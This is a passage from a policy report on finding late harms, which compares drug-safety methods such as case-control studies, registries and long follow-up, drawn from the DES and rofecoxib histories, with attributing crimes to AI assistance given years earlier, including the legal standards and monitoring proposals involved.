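Some analysts deliberately leave out late events. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* recommends counting only events within a limited time after the first dose, provided that this period captures nearly all the harm the drug causes. This is sensible for an allergic reaction, because most later cases would have other causes. But to choose the period, an analyst has to know how long the harm takes to appear, and nobody knows that for a late effect that hasn't been discovered.

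Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, measured how long signals took to appear in US reports on six drugs. Signals took 2 to 10 months to appear for reactions already on the label at launch, and 18 to 44 months for reactions not listed. The study left out cancers and other reactions that take a long time to develop, so even the longer range applies to fairly quick harms.

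Much of that time passed between patients falling ill and their reports being recorded. The diabetes drug exenatide went on sale in April 2005, and a signal for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, appeared after 33 to 44 months. Hashiguchi and colleagues calculated that it would have appeared within five months if every report had arrived 15 days after the patient fell ill. For liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time from illness to report fell from 328 days to 16 after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a warning. Such a warning can speed up reports only once someone suspects the harm.

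Voluntary reports are also right-truncated, because they include only people who have already fallen ill. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues examined 64 French cases of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in patients who had taken a group of anti-inflammatory drugs (*Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, 2014). Correcting for truncation lengthened the estimated average delay before onset by at least 58 weeks.

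The error can be much larger. In one simulation, the true average delay was 20 time units, and only a quarter of cases had delays short enough to fit within the longest possible observation window. The uncorrected estimate implied an average of about two. With 500 cases, the corrected estimates were far closer, but the method was given the correct shape of the delay distribution, which analysts of real reports have to assume.

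### Diethylstilbestrol: a rare cancer in the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen that chemists first made in 1938. In 1947, the FDA approved it for preventing miscarriage, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018). In the early 1950s, a trial in Chicago found that it did not work, but doctors kept prescribing it. Doctors who examined the newborns of treated mothers found nothing abnormal, Herbst (2015) recalls in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*.

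Herbst was a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. From 1966, he and his colleagues saw teenagers and young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had never before recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during the pregnancy and wondered whether it was related to the illness.

To test the idea, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer ran a *case-control study*, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of people who don't, and reported it in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). For each of eight patients, aged 15 to 22, they found four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her, 32 controls in all. They asked the mothers of both groups the same questions about the pregnancy, covering medicines, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking and X-rays.

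Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. None of the 32 control mothers had, according to the study's abstract, though UChicago Medicine reports that one had. The discrepancy hardly matters, since either split would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Later in 1971, the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. Lawsuits followed, often over which company had made the tablets.

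Such a small study could succeed because the cancer was almost unknown in young women, so eight patients in one place stood out. Estimates of how many American women took DES in pregnancy range from 2 million to 4.8 million, but only about one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed this cancer. Herbst and colleagues also checked the records of 675 patients treated with DES at another Boston hospital and found a single case. A doctor who had followed only those 675 pregnancies would have had little reason to suspect the drug.

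In 1971 Herbst and a colleague also set up a registry, which has since collected more than 700 cases. It accepts patients whether or not their mothers took DES, and about two-thirds have a history of exposure. The average age at diagnosis was 19, but the oldest exposed patient was 62. Researchers could not have seen such a long delay in the eight patients of 1971, because the first daughters exposed after the 1947 approval were then only in their early twenties.

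### The harms that the rare cancer led to

The cancer was only a small part of the harm from DES. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) combined three studies from the 1970s that had followed 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women. The table shows the share of each group that had each problem by age 45, or by age 55 for the cancers.

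| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed | Extra cases per 1,000 exposed women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature birth, among women who had given birth | 53.3% | 17.8% | About 350 |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% | About 180 |
| Breast cancer from the age of 40 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 17 |
| Clear-cell cancer of the vagina or cervix | 0.1% | No cases | 1 |

DES left well over a hundred women infertile for each one who developed the rare cancer. But infertility has many causes, and a doctor seeing an infertile woman in 1975 would have had no reason to suspect tablets her mother had taken. Researchers could measure the effect on fertility only because they had lists of exposed and unexposed women and had stayed in touch with both groups.

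One of those lists came from the failed Chicago trial, which had tested whether DES prevented miscarriages and had recorded which mothers received it. More than 20 years later, researchers traced the children and persuaded 83% of the exposed daughters and 77% of the unexposed ones to take part in a new study. The trial's own follow-up had ended in the 1950s, but its records made the later study possible.

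Dropout was moderate for a study of this length. About 14% of the exposed women and 13% of the others could not be found or did not answer any of the combined study's three questionnaires between 1994 and 2001. Hoover and colleagues had cancer data on these women only up to an average age of 31, too early to show whether the women got breast cancer after 40. The women who responded had reached an average age of 48.

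### Rofecoxib: more of a common disease

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attack. No cluster of unusual cases could have revealed this, because heart attacks are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs, and one caused by rofecoxib looks like any other.

The first strong evidence came from a large trial in 2000, in which patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them, and the trial had no placebo group to settle the question. Many people accepted the naproxen explanation, and rofecoxib stayed on sale.

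Another trial, APPROVe, ended the dispute. It tested whether three years of rofecoxib could stop bowel polyps from returning, comparing the drug with a placebo in 2,587 patients. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks or similar events caused by blood clots. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled 18 trials and found little evidence that the risk depended on how long a trial had lasted. This casts doubt on the idea that the harm was a late effect, which came from APPROVe, where the difference became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. By the end of 2000, the trials contained 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and those on rofecoxib were 2.3 times as likely to have one, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 4.33. Any protection from naproxen was too small to explain the difference. The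 analysis concludes that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier, so much of the delay came from people not combining evidence they already had.

The trial's planned follow-up for harm was also short, ending 14 days after treatment, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). After stopping the treatment early, the investigators extended the follow-up and reached 84% of participants. Health Imaging's *Lancet: Vioxx substantially increases risk of stroke, MI and death* reports that the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and certain deaths was 79% higher with rofecoxib over the whole period, compared with 112% higher during treatment and the 14 days after it.

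*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) drew further evidence from members' prescription and hospital records at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation. Among 1.4 million users of arthritis painkillers, 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease between 1999 and 2001. Only 68 of them were taking rofecoxib at the time. After adjustment for other risks, the odds of either event were 1.59 times as high for rofecoxib users as for users of celecoxib, a similar drug.

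If that estimate is right, about 25 of the 68 would have been spared had they taken celecoxib instead, but nobody can tell which 25. With DES, by contrast, Hoover and colleagues found four clear-cell cancers, compared with the 0.1 expected from national rates, so the drug almost certainly caused nearly all of them.

| | DES and clear-cell cancer | Rofecoxib and heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in risk | About 39-fold, compared with US women in general | 1.59-fold, compared with celecoxib |
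| Share of exposed patients' cases due to the drug | About 97% | About 37% |
| Evidence that revealed it | 8 patients and 32 controls | Trials with thousands of patients, and records of 1.4 million people |

The two histories suggest that people find late harms when the outcome is rare and distinctive, or when somebody recorded who was exposed and followed them. A late rise in a common harm, with no record of who was exposed, could go unnoticed indefinitely. Both histories involve harms that people eventually found, however, and nobody knows how many late effects of medicines remain undiscovered.

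### Tools for waiting

Regulators now sometimes plan for late effects from the start. For certain gene therapies, the FDA asks developers to follow patients for up to 15 years. Some of these treatments insert new genes into a patient's DNA, which could cause cancer long after a single dose. Clinics know the name of everyone they treat, so the developer starts with a complete list of patients to follow. A patient who is healthy after five years is recorded as right-censored, which means those five years count as data even though a late effect could still appear.

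A disease registry records everyone with a particular illness and then looks back for earlier exposures. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide treat diabetes and obesity. They have caused medullary thyroid cancer, a rare type, in rats and mice. The thyroid cells where this cancer starts have fewer of the receptors these drugs act on in humans than in rodents, so people may not face the same risk. The FDA still had manufacturers set up a registry to collect new cases of this cancer and check whether the patients had used the drugs.

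Voluntary reports could not have shown whether these drugs raise the risk of thyroid cancer. *Evaluation of the safety profile of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* (Anatriello, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 35,000 reports on the drugs in the European Medicines Agency's database from January 2022 to September 2024, more than half of them from outside the European Economic Area. Thyroid cancer made up a smaller share of the reports for semaglutide than for the newer drug tirzepatide, but the difference was no longer significant among patients treated for the same condition. The analysis also compared the drugs only with each other, so it would not have detected an increase in risk that both shared.

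European regulators have concluded that the available evidence does not support a causal link with thyroid cancer, but they asked the manufacturers to keep monitoring. Tirzepatide received European approval in 2022, so the reports could hardly include cases of a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

If nobody recorded the exposure, researchers can sometimes use a rough substitute, such as year of birth. American cancer registries do not record what a patient's mother took during pregnancy, so White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, compared women born from 1947 to 1971, when doctors prescribed DES, with women born earlier. The women born in the DES years had higher rates of this cancer. The method is crude because most of them were never exposed, but it can work when the disease is rare and has few other causes.

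Linked health records, such as Kaiser's, let researchers study a large population without contacting anyone, but researchers still have to choose whom to compare. One comparison group in the rofecoxib study was people who had stopped taking rofecoxib or similar painkillers more than 60 days earlier. That choice is reasonable if the effect wears off. But if a drug caused heart attacks years after the last tablet, those heart attacks would occur in the comparison group and make the drug look safer than it is. A study that compared current chatbot users with former ones would have the same flaw, because former users may still have skills or plans they got from the chatbot.

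### Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

The mothers in the DES study had good reason to answer honestly because they wanted to know what had made their daughters ill, but offenders have reasons to lie about using AI. Suppose 60% of convicted fraudsters and 30% of similar people without convictions had asked a chatbot for the relevant kind of help. If half of those fraudsters deny it, both groups report 30% and the study finds no link. Some offenders might instead exaggerate the chatbot's role to shift the blame.

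Searching phones and computers would not remove the problem. Police search the devices of suspects but not those of comparable people who have committed no crime, so researchers would find more AI use among offenders even if both groups had used it equally. Herbst and colleagues avoided this by asking every mother the same questions.

AI companies' records could be more useful than pharmacy records in one respect, because they show exactly what help a person received and when, whereas pharmacy records don't show whether the patient took the tablets. But under the companies' retention periods, the text of a conversation may be gone within two years, and researchers found the link between DES and cancer 24 years after the drug was approved.

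A second difference is that a chatbot's advice does harm only if someone chooses to act on it, whereas DES damaged a daughter's tissues without anyone deciding to hurt her. People who plan an attack are more likely to seek help with one, so users who ask about explosives would probably commit more attacks than other people even if the chatbot told them nothing useful. Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem. Doctors often gave DES to women who had bled during pregnancy or miscarried before, and the 1971 study found that those conditions were also linked to the cancer, though less strongly than DES was. Herbst and colleagues thought the DES prescriptions explained this weaker link.

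The usual remedy in medicine is a randomized trial, as with rofecoxib, but nobody can run one with real attacks as the outcome. Drug safety researchers have some experience with harms that involve a person's own actions. One of the six reactions Hashiguchi and colleagues studied was suicidal behaviour in people taking varenicline, a drug for giving up smoking. In those cases the person who acted was the patient, so doctors knew whose medicines to check, but investigators of a fraud or an intrusion may not have a suspect.

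AI models also change much faster than drugs. DES was the same molecule in 1971 as in 1938, so a finding about old prescriptions applied directly to new ones. Anthropic released successors to its 5.1 models after about ten weeks. If researchers discover in 2036 that a model from 2026 helped people cause harm, that model may no longer be in use. The discovery would still be useful if later models give similar help, but researchers would need separate evidence that they do. Even closely related drugs can differ, as rofecoxib and celecoxib did in the Kaiser data.

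Finally, researchers lack a *background rate*, the amount of harm to expect without the exposure. Hoover and colleagues could look up how many clear-cell cancers to expect among women of each age. Crime statistics cover frauds and murders, but no one has counted how many people with a particular set of interests or grievances would offend without AI. That number gets harder to estimate as chatbots spread, because fewer people remain who have never used one. Figures from before November 2022 are a poor substitute because policing, the economy and the internet have since changed.

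### Which tools survive

Of the drug-safety methods, voluntary reporting is the least suited to finding late harms from AI misuse. A reporting ratio could show that one model has an unusual share of complaints about harms such as fake images, where victims can see that AI was involved. When the harm surfaces years later, the person most likely to know that AI played a part is the offender, who will seldom report it. Reporters would also have to name the model, which outsiders often cannot do.

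Case-control studies could still work for a rare and distinctive harm, such as a nerve agent attack by people with no training in chemistry. Aum Shinrikyo carried out a nerve agent attack without AI, but it had trained scientists and years of work behind it. Researchers would have to define the exposure narrowly, as asking a chatbot for help with a particular step, because in 2026 a large share of any control group has used a chatbot, whereas at most one of the 32 control mothers had taken DES. To establish that exposure, they would need either the conversation or a truthful witness. A handful of cases would reveal little about ordinary fraud, which is common like heart disease rather than rare like clear-cell cancer.

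A registry would also work fairly well for AI misuse, because it starts with the harm and so doesn't need a list of users. After every serious attack of a certain type, investigators would ask the same questions about AI and record the answers even when they found no AI use. A registry limited to AI-related attacks could not show whether AI use was more common in that type of attack than elsewhere. The DES registry accepts patients without known exposure for the same reason. Offenders could still conceal old conversations, so the registry would undercount attacks that happened years after the AI assistance.

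Long-term follow-up suits products with a short list of known users, such as gene therapies. A restricted model such as Claude Mythos 5.1 fits that description better than a free chatbot does. But the organisations with access have already passed a check, so they are probably among the users least likely to cause deliberate harm. The more worrying users have ordinary accounts, sometimes under false names.

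A company could still follow the accounts it has flagged and similar unflagged accounts, if the law allowed it to link them to court records. The unflagged accounts would provide at least a rough background rate, although the difference in motives would remain. The study would have to be very large. If one flagged user in 10,000 later committed a serious attack, the expected number of attacks in a study the size of Hoover's, with 4,653 exposed people, would be about 0.5, however many years it ran.

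## Tracing late damage to earlier AI assistance

A large enough study of users could show how often harm follows AI assistance, but after an attack, victims and courts want to know whether AI contributed to that particular attack. *Attribution* means establishing that specific AI assistance caused a specific harm or made it more likely. Investigators have to find out whether the offender used AI, which model provided what help, and whether the help made a difference.

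Evidence that someone used an AI product does not establish that it helped them. In April 2026, two graduate students at the University of South Florida went missing. Prosecutors say that a roommate of one of them had asked ChatGPT days earlier what would happen if someone put a person in a rubbish bag and threw it in a dumpster. ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous. Levenson (2026), in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, reports that prosecutors have charged the man with two murders and that he had not yet entered a plea. If the allegation is true, police know that he used AI and which product, but that answer gave him no help.

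### Did the offender use AI?

The messages in the Florida case date from 13 to 23 April, shortly before and after the disappearances. In a case over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, federal prosecutors cite a suspect's request for a picture of people running from a fire. They also say he was trying to create an innocent explanation when, after reporting the fire, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts one. His lawyer objects that chat logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene", and he has pleaded not guilty.

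In both cases, prosecutors use the chats as evidence of what the suspect was thinking, much as they use Google searches. They don't have to show that the chatbot contributed to the crime, so they have little reason to look for lessons or advice the chatbot gave years earlier.

Those older chats are also harder to find, because the phone, the account and the provider's copy may all be gone. Sometimes a backup or screenshot survives by chance.

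An unsuccessful search is therefore weaker evidence that AI was not involved when more time has passed. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all offenders of some kind had help from AI, and police find the chats in 80% of cases where the help was recent. If police find nothing, the chance that AI was involved falls from 50% to about 17%. If the help came three years earlier and police find such chats only 10% of the time, the chance after an unsuccessful search is still about 47%. A researcher who recorded both cases as "no AI" would be much more likely to be wrong about the older one.

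### Which model gave what help?

A suspect's admission that he used ChatGPT doesn't identify the model, because OpenAI has offered many models under that name. He may also have used several companies' chatbots, in which case each company has only part of the record.

If the conversation is gone, investigators could try to reproduce it by asking the same model the same question. This works only if the provider still has the model, and providers retire old models. Investigators would also need the offender's wording, the earlier messages, and the provider's instructions and filters from that day. Even then, the answer could differ, because chatbot output is partly random. Asking the question 100 times could show whether the model usually refuses or usually gives a working method, but not which answer the offender received.

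Companies could preserve retired models, along with their settings and filters, to help trace late damage. A preserved model might be most useful for testing an offender's story. If he claims that a chatbot gave him detailed instructions, but the old model refuses in all of a thousand attempts, the claim becomes doubtful.

Experts can still rerun an open-weight model years later, but the offender ran it on his own computer, so no provider has a log. If he modified the model, experts need his version, which may be lost with the computer.

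Some traceability methods put the evidence into the output. A text watermark, for example, is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that software can detect later. It could connect a saved document with a company's models long after the chat is gone. However, rewriting or translating the text can remove the pattern, and someone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermark off. A watermark also cannot mark what a person has learned. The warehouse worker wrote his program himself, two years after his lessons, so it would contain no watermark.

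A provider could also delete a conversation but keep its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. If a copy of the conversation was later found on an old laptop, a matching fingerprint would confirm that nobody had altered it. This would help against offenders who exaggerate the chatbot's role, but it could not recover a conversation that nobody saved.

### Did the help make a difference?

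Even with the complete conversation, investigators cannot observe what the offender would have done without the AI's help. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates this difficulty with an example in which a trial finds that 12% of people with headaches recover without aspirin and 30% recover with it. Ann takes aspirin for her headache and recovers. The trial gives her a good reason to take aspirin next time, but she may be one of the people who would have recovered anyway.

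The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who attempt a task succeed without AI, and that AI multiplies the chance of success by R. If R is 1.42, the estimate from the Active Site trial, 142 people succeed with AI. If AI never prevents a success, the original 100 are among them, and the other 42 needed the AI. That is 42 out of 142, or about 30%. In general,

share of AI-assisted successes that needed AI = (R − 1)/R

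| R | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Share that needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 100 | 142 | 30% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 2.62 | 100 | 262 | 62% |
| 3.5 | 100 | 350 | 71% |

The 1.42 comes from harmless laboratory tasks, so the 30% is an illustration, not an estimate for real attacks. The third row uses the upper end of the trial's 95% interval, an interval that also includes no effect. The last row uses the rough ratio of success rates from the computer-based biology study. The study's odds ratio of 4.16 would give 76%, which is too high. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that the two kinds of ratio are close when the outcome is rare.

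The share passes one half only when R exceeds 2. This matters in court because a civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, explain in a manual for judges that some American courts have accepted a doubled risk as enough evidence for a jury to consider. Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025) updated that manual in *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*. In 2004, a federal court in California required a doubled risk as proof that silicone breast implants had caused a claimant's illness, according to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025).

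A victim who relied on an R of 1.42 would fail that test, but the test assumes that AI never prevents a success. In the Active Site trial, chatbots often recommended the wrong plan for one task. Suppose AI spoils 30 of the 100 successes that people would have had without it and adds 72 new ones. The total is still 142 and R is still 1.42, but 72 of the 142 successes, or 51%, needed the AI. Dawid and colleagues therefore treat (R − 1)/R as a minimum, so an R below 2 does not show that AI probably made no difference.

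The formula also requires people with and without AI to be otherwise alike. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) points out that writers on attribution rarely state either assumption. Offenders choose whether to use AI, so outside a randomized trial the two groups may differ.

### From a group to one defendant

If the assumptions hold, 42 is a fair estimate of how many of the 142 successes needed AI, and a government could use such a figure to judge a safeguard. The estimate would be too low if AI also encouraged people to try. With 20% more attempts, AI would multiply successes by 1.42 × 1.2, or about 1.7, and the share that needed AI would rise from about 30% to 41%.

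The figure is much less informative about a single defendant. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are complete beginners, and AI raises their successes from 10 to 50. The other 900 hardly benefit, and their successes rise from 90 to 92. The total still goes from 100 to 142, so the average chance that a successful person needed AI is about 30%. But the chance is 80% for a successful beginner and about 2% for anyone else who succeeded.

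Facts about the individual can improve the estimate. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which heredity explains half of the cases that occur without exposure. If doctors can rule out heredity for one patient, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough to make the exposure the more likely cause. Similarly, investigators might rule out other sources of help by showing that an offender had no training, accomplice or manual.

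Delay makes it harder to rule out other sources. An offender who acts the day after a chat may have consulted nothing else. One who acts three years later has probably also read web pages, watched videos and used newer models, any of which could have taught him the same thing.

The answer also depends on what would have replaced the AI. Dawid and colleagues note that Ann might otherwise have taken a different painkiller or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. A provider can argue that the offender would have asked a competitor's chatbot, in which case R for its own model is close to 1. A victim will prefer a comparison with no AI. If the provider's argument succeeded in every case, no provider would be responsible for harm that chatbots had collectively made possible.

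### Help that only saves time

The formula is unreliable when AI only speeds up something that would have happened anyway, because the result depends on when somebody counts the damage, as it does in an uplift trial with a time limit. If AI cuts the time people need to prepare an attack from five years to three, the formula gives 100% after four years and zero after six.

The AI still brought every attack forward by two years. Without it, the victims might have been different people, and the police would have had two more years in which to stop the attacks. Medicine has the same problem, since studies of most chronic diseases cannot distinguish additional cases from cases that came earlier. *Causality and Association* describes this as a bias in the defendant's favour. A longer study normally helps detect delayed harm, but here it would remove the effect from the result.

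### When nobody can identify the maker

American courts faced a similar loss of evidence with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a pregnancy drug that caused cancer in some of the patients' daughters. Judith Sindell sued over a tumour she blamed on the DES her mother had taken, but she could not identify the manufacturer because about 200 companies had used the same formula and too many years had passed. Most DES suits decided by then had failed for this reason.

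In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), four of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California allowed Sindell's case to go ahead. They started from an earlier case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. Each hunter was liable unless he could clear himself. That rule did not fit a case with 200 possible drug makers, because the one responsible might not be among those sued.

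The majority therefore based liability on market share. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's tablets. A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own tablets had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had not caused the plaintiff's injury.

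Market-share liability would suit AI misuse poorly. DES was the same drug whichever company made it, but one chatbot may refuse a question that another answers in detail, so a careful provider would pay for harm that a careless one assisted. Nobody knows each company's share of the dangerous requests, and open-weight models have no sales figures for private use. Sindell also knew that her mother had taken DES, whereas someone harmed years after the AI assistance may be unable to prove that the offender used AI.

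Another part of the court's reasoning may be more useful. The majority held that the companies had helped create the lack of proof by marketing a drug with delayed effects, so a negligent company should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim. A victim could make the same argument against an AI company that had deleted the relevant chat. The company would reply that it deletes chats to protect its users' privacy, a reason the DES makers did not have.

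### Deadlines for late claims

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) lets victims claim compensation without proving that a company was careless, but they must still prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between the two. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must adopt their national laws by the same December date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

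| Time limit | When it starts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| For starting a claim | When victims know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible | 3 years |
| Final cut-off | When the product goes on the market | 10 years |
| Final cut-off if a personal injury is slow to appear | When the product goes on the market | 25 years |

The three-year limit suits delayed harm because it starts on discovery, but the ten-year cut-off starts when the product goes on the market. Suppose a model goes on the market in January 2027 and helps a user in 2029 who carries out an attack in 2035, and a trial reveals the AI's role in June 2036. The victims have only until January 2037 to sue. If the trial takes place in 2038, they are too late, although they could not have known earlier. A substantial modification of the product restarts the ten years, but an ordinary update does not.

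The 25-year cut-off would probably not help these victims. It covers the "latency of a personal injury", and the directive's preamble refers to symptoms that emerge slowly according to medical evidence. Someone who develops cancer 20 years after a chemical attack could qualify, but someone injured instantly in an attack that took 12 years to prepare apparently could not, because the delay came before the attack.

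Other limits would exclude many cases of misuse. Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, so the warehouse worker's employer could not recover the cost of its deleted orders. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The preamble also excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is information, while a victim could argue that the defect is in the software that produced it, and the directive does not explicitly settle the point.

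Victims get some help with proof. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the causal link too hard to prove, the court must presume that link once the victim shows it is likely. The company can rebut both presumptions.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company still has, so it would probably not apply to a chat the company had lawfully deleted. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies to account for the 25-year period in their insurance and document retention. Companies may therefore keep design documents and test results longer, but the directive does not change data protection law, which limits how long they can keep personal conversations.

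### The offender's later choice

Even with complete records and a claim filed in time, a victim's case can fail because someone else chose to commit the crime. Courts in the United States and Canada often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have foreseen it or had a duty to guard against it.

British Columbia's suit against OpenAI relies on what the company knew. The province filed it in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police about the shooter in June 2025, that the company's leaders did not act, and that a warning could have prevented the attack. The province wants OpenAI to pay the costs of the attack and to change how it handles such conversations. On this view, the shooter's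 choice does not excuse the company, because violence by the user was the danger a warning would have addressed. OpenAI has said that the shooter's account did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

The dispute over the Florida State University shooting is more about the help itself. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the suspect "significant advice". In the civil suit, OpenAI denies that it could have foreseen the attack or had a duty to warn.

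OpenAI has a reasonable case. Most people who ask about guns or poisons never hurt anyone, and a provider liable for whatever its users later decide to do would have to refuse many harmless questions or watch its users much more closely. A long delay strengthens this argument, because the offender had more time to reconsider and other people had more chances to stop him. Particular crimes may also be hard to foresee. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating the misuse of advanced models are immature.

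But delay does not make the help less important. If a man tells a locksmith that he wants to rob his neighbour, and the locksmith teaches him to open the neighbour's door, the lesson contributes as much to a burglary three years later as to one the next day. As Dawid and colleagues point out, an event can have several causes, so the offender's choice can be one cause and the chatbot's help another. Similarly, under the EU directive, if a defective product and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's act does not reduce the company's liability to the victim.

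The case for holding a provider responsible is therefore strongest when it had clear signs of the user's intention at the time, which is what British Columbia alleges. Those signs count just as much if the attack comes years later, provided some record of them survives. The warehouse worker gave no such signs in 2023, so a claim against his chatbot's provider would probably fail even if every message still existed.

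## Proposals for monitoring over years

Investigators can connect damage with AI assistance given years earlier only if somebody recorded the assistance and kept the record. Researchers have published several plans for monitoring AI after its release, but these mainly suit harms that people notice quickly or gradual harm to users. Misuse that surfaces years later would need further measures.

### Reporting adverse events

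In medicine, an adverse event is harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes that governments collect adverse event reports about AI, covering failures, unexpected behaviour and misuse. Both developers and the people and firms who use their models would file reports. Stanford HAI argues that the most serious risks often emerge only after release. It cites social media as a warning, because the companies had no duty to track harms systematically and policymakers reacted only after crises.

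In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) explain that to create such a reporting system, lawmakers would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who files it and by when, who may read it, and what penalties or legal protections apply. Drawing partly on 21 studies of American reporting systems, they recommend starting with a narrow list of severe events, since a broad definition could overwhelm an agency with minor reports. Developers would have to report the severe events, and anyone could report lesser ones. The agency would then revise the list as it learned more. California has similarly amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data.

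This design would help with delayed misuse only if someone recognised the AI's part in it. Gailmard and colleagues describe adverse-event reporting as passive monitoring, in which an agency waits for reports to arrive. Many of their examples are obvious events with short reporting deadlines, such as one day for self-driving car crashes and 72 hours for serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure firms. The warehouse worker's employer could have met a 72-hour deadline but reported the problem as a faulty server.

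### Monitoring users over time

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell propose three tiers of outside evaluation, organised by the age of the user. In the first tier, simulated users continuously probe models already on the market. In the second, experts such as child psychologists examine the problems the simulations reveal. The third adapts drug-safety monitoring to real use. Evaluators would compare each age group with its own baseline, because longer sessions might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependency among teenagers. The evaluators would have to be financially independent of the AI companies.

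In *Long-term Measurements*, a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) discuss changes in users' thinking, feelings and relationships that a single conversation would not reveal. They compare someone who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation with someone who does so in ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is similar, but the weekly pattern may be more serious. The trials they review lasted between three and twelve weeks. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of how users change, collect data over longer periods, and use the results to train models.

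Both papers chiefly concern harm to users, but some of their ideas could apply to misuse. Mitchell and colleagues note that people's goals change over months, so using a method that assumes a fixed goal will lead to misreading them. The warehouse worker is an example. Their attention to elapsed time is also relevant to an offender who spreads questions over a year. Testers could have a simulated user ask the AI Security Institute's twelve fraud questions over many sessions to see whether a company's monitoring connects them. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that current simulations cover only a few sessions and become unrealistic over longer periods.

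Williams and Scurrell propose passing findings to companies and authorities based on their severity rather than their number. This also suits delayed misuse, because one well-documented attack could prompt an investigation, whereas a reporting ratio usually needs at least three reports.

Outcomes are much harder to measure for misuse. A participant in a loneliness study can fill in a questionnaire every month, but a fraudster is unlikely to report his own crimes, and his victims may never have used the chatbot. Monitoring therefore has to link data from inside the product to evidence from outside it.

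Four measures could help make that connection. This report infers them from the methods of drug safety, insurance and criminal investigation; they do not come from these papers. Governments and companies have taken small steps towards some of them.

### A standard question about AI in investigations

As in a disease registry, police and cybersecurity investigators could complete a form at the end of every serious case, recording whether they had looked for AI use and what they had found. If they found any, they would add the product, the kind of help, and the dates of the first and last relevant conversations. The form would have separate boxes for "looked and found nothing" and "did not look", so that cases where nobody searched for old conversations would not count as evidence that AI played no part.

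These records would supply the dates that incident databases lack and that researchers need to estimate latency.

The FBI has started to count AI-related crime, but it relies on complaints. The 2025 report from its Internet Crime Complaint Center was the first to include a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints out of more than a million (about 2%), with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion (about 4%). The FBI said the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims rarely know whether a fraudster learned his methods from a chatbot, and they almost never know when he did.

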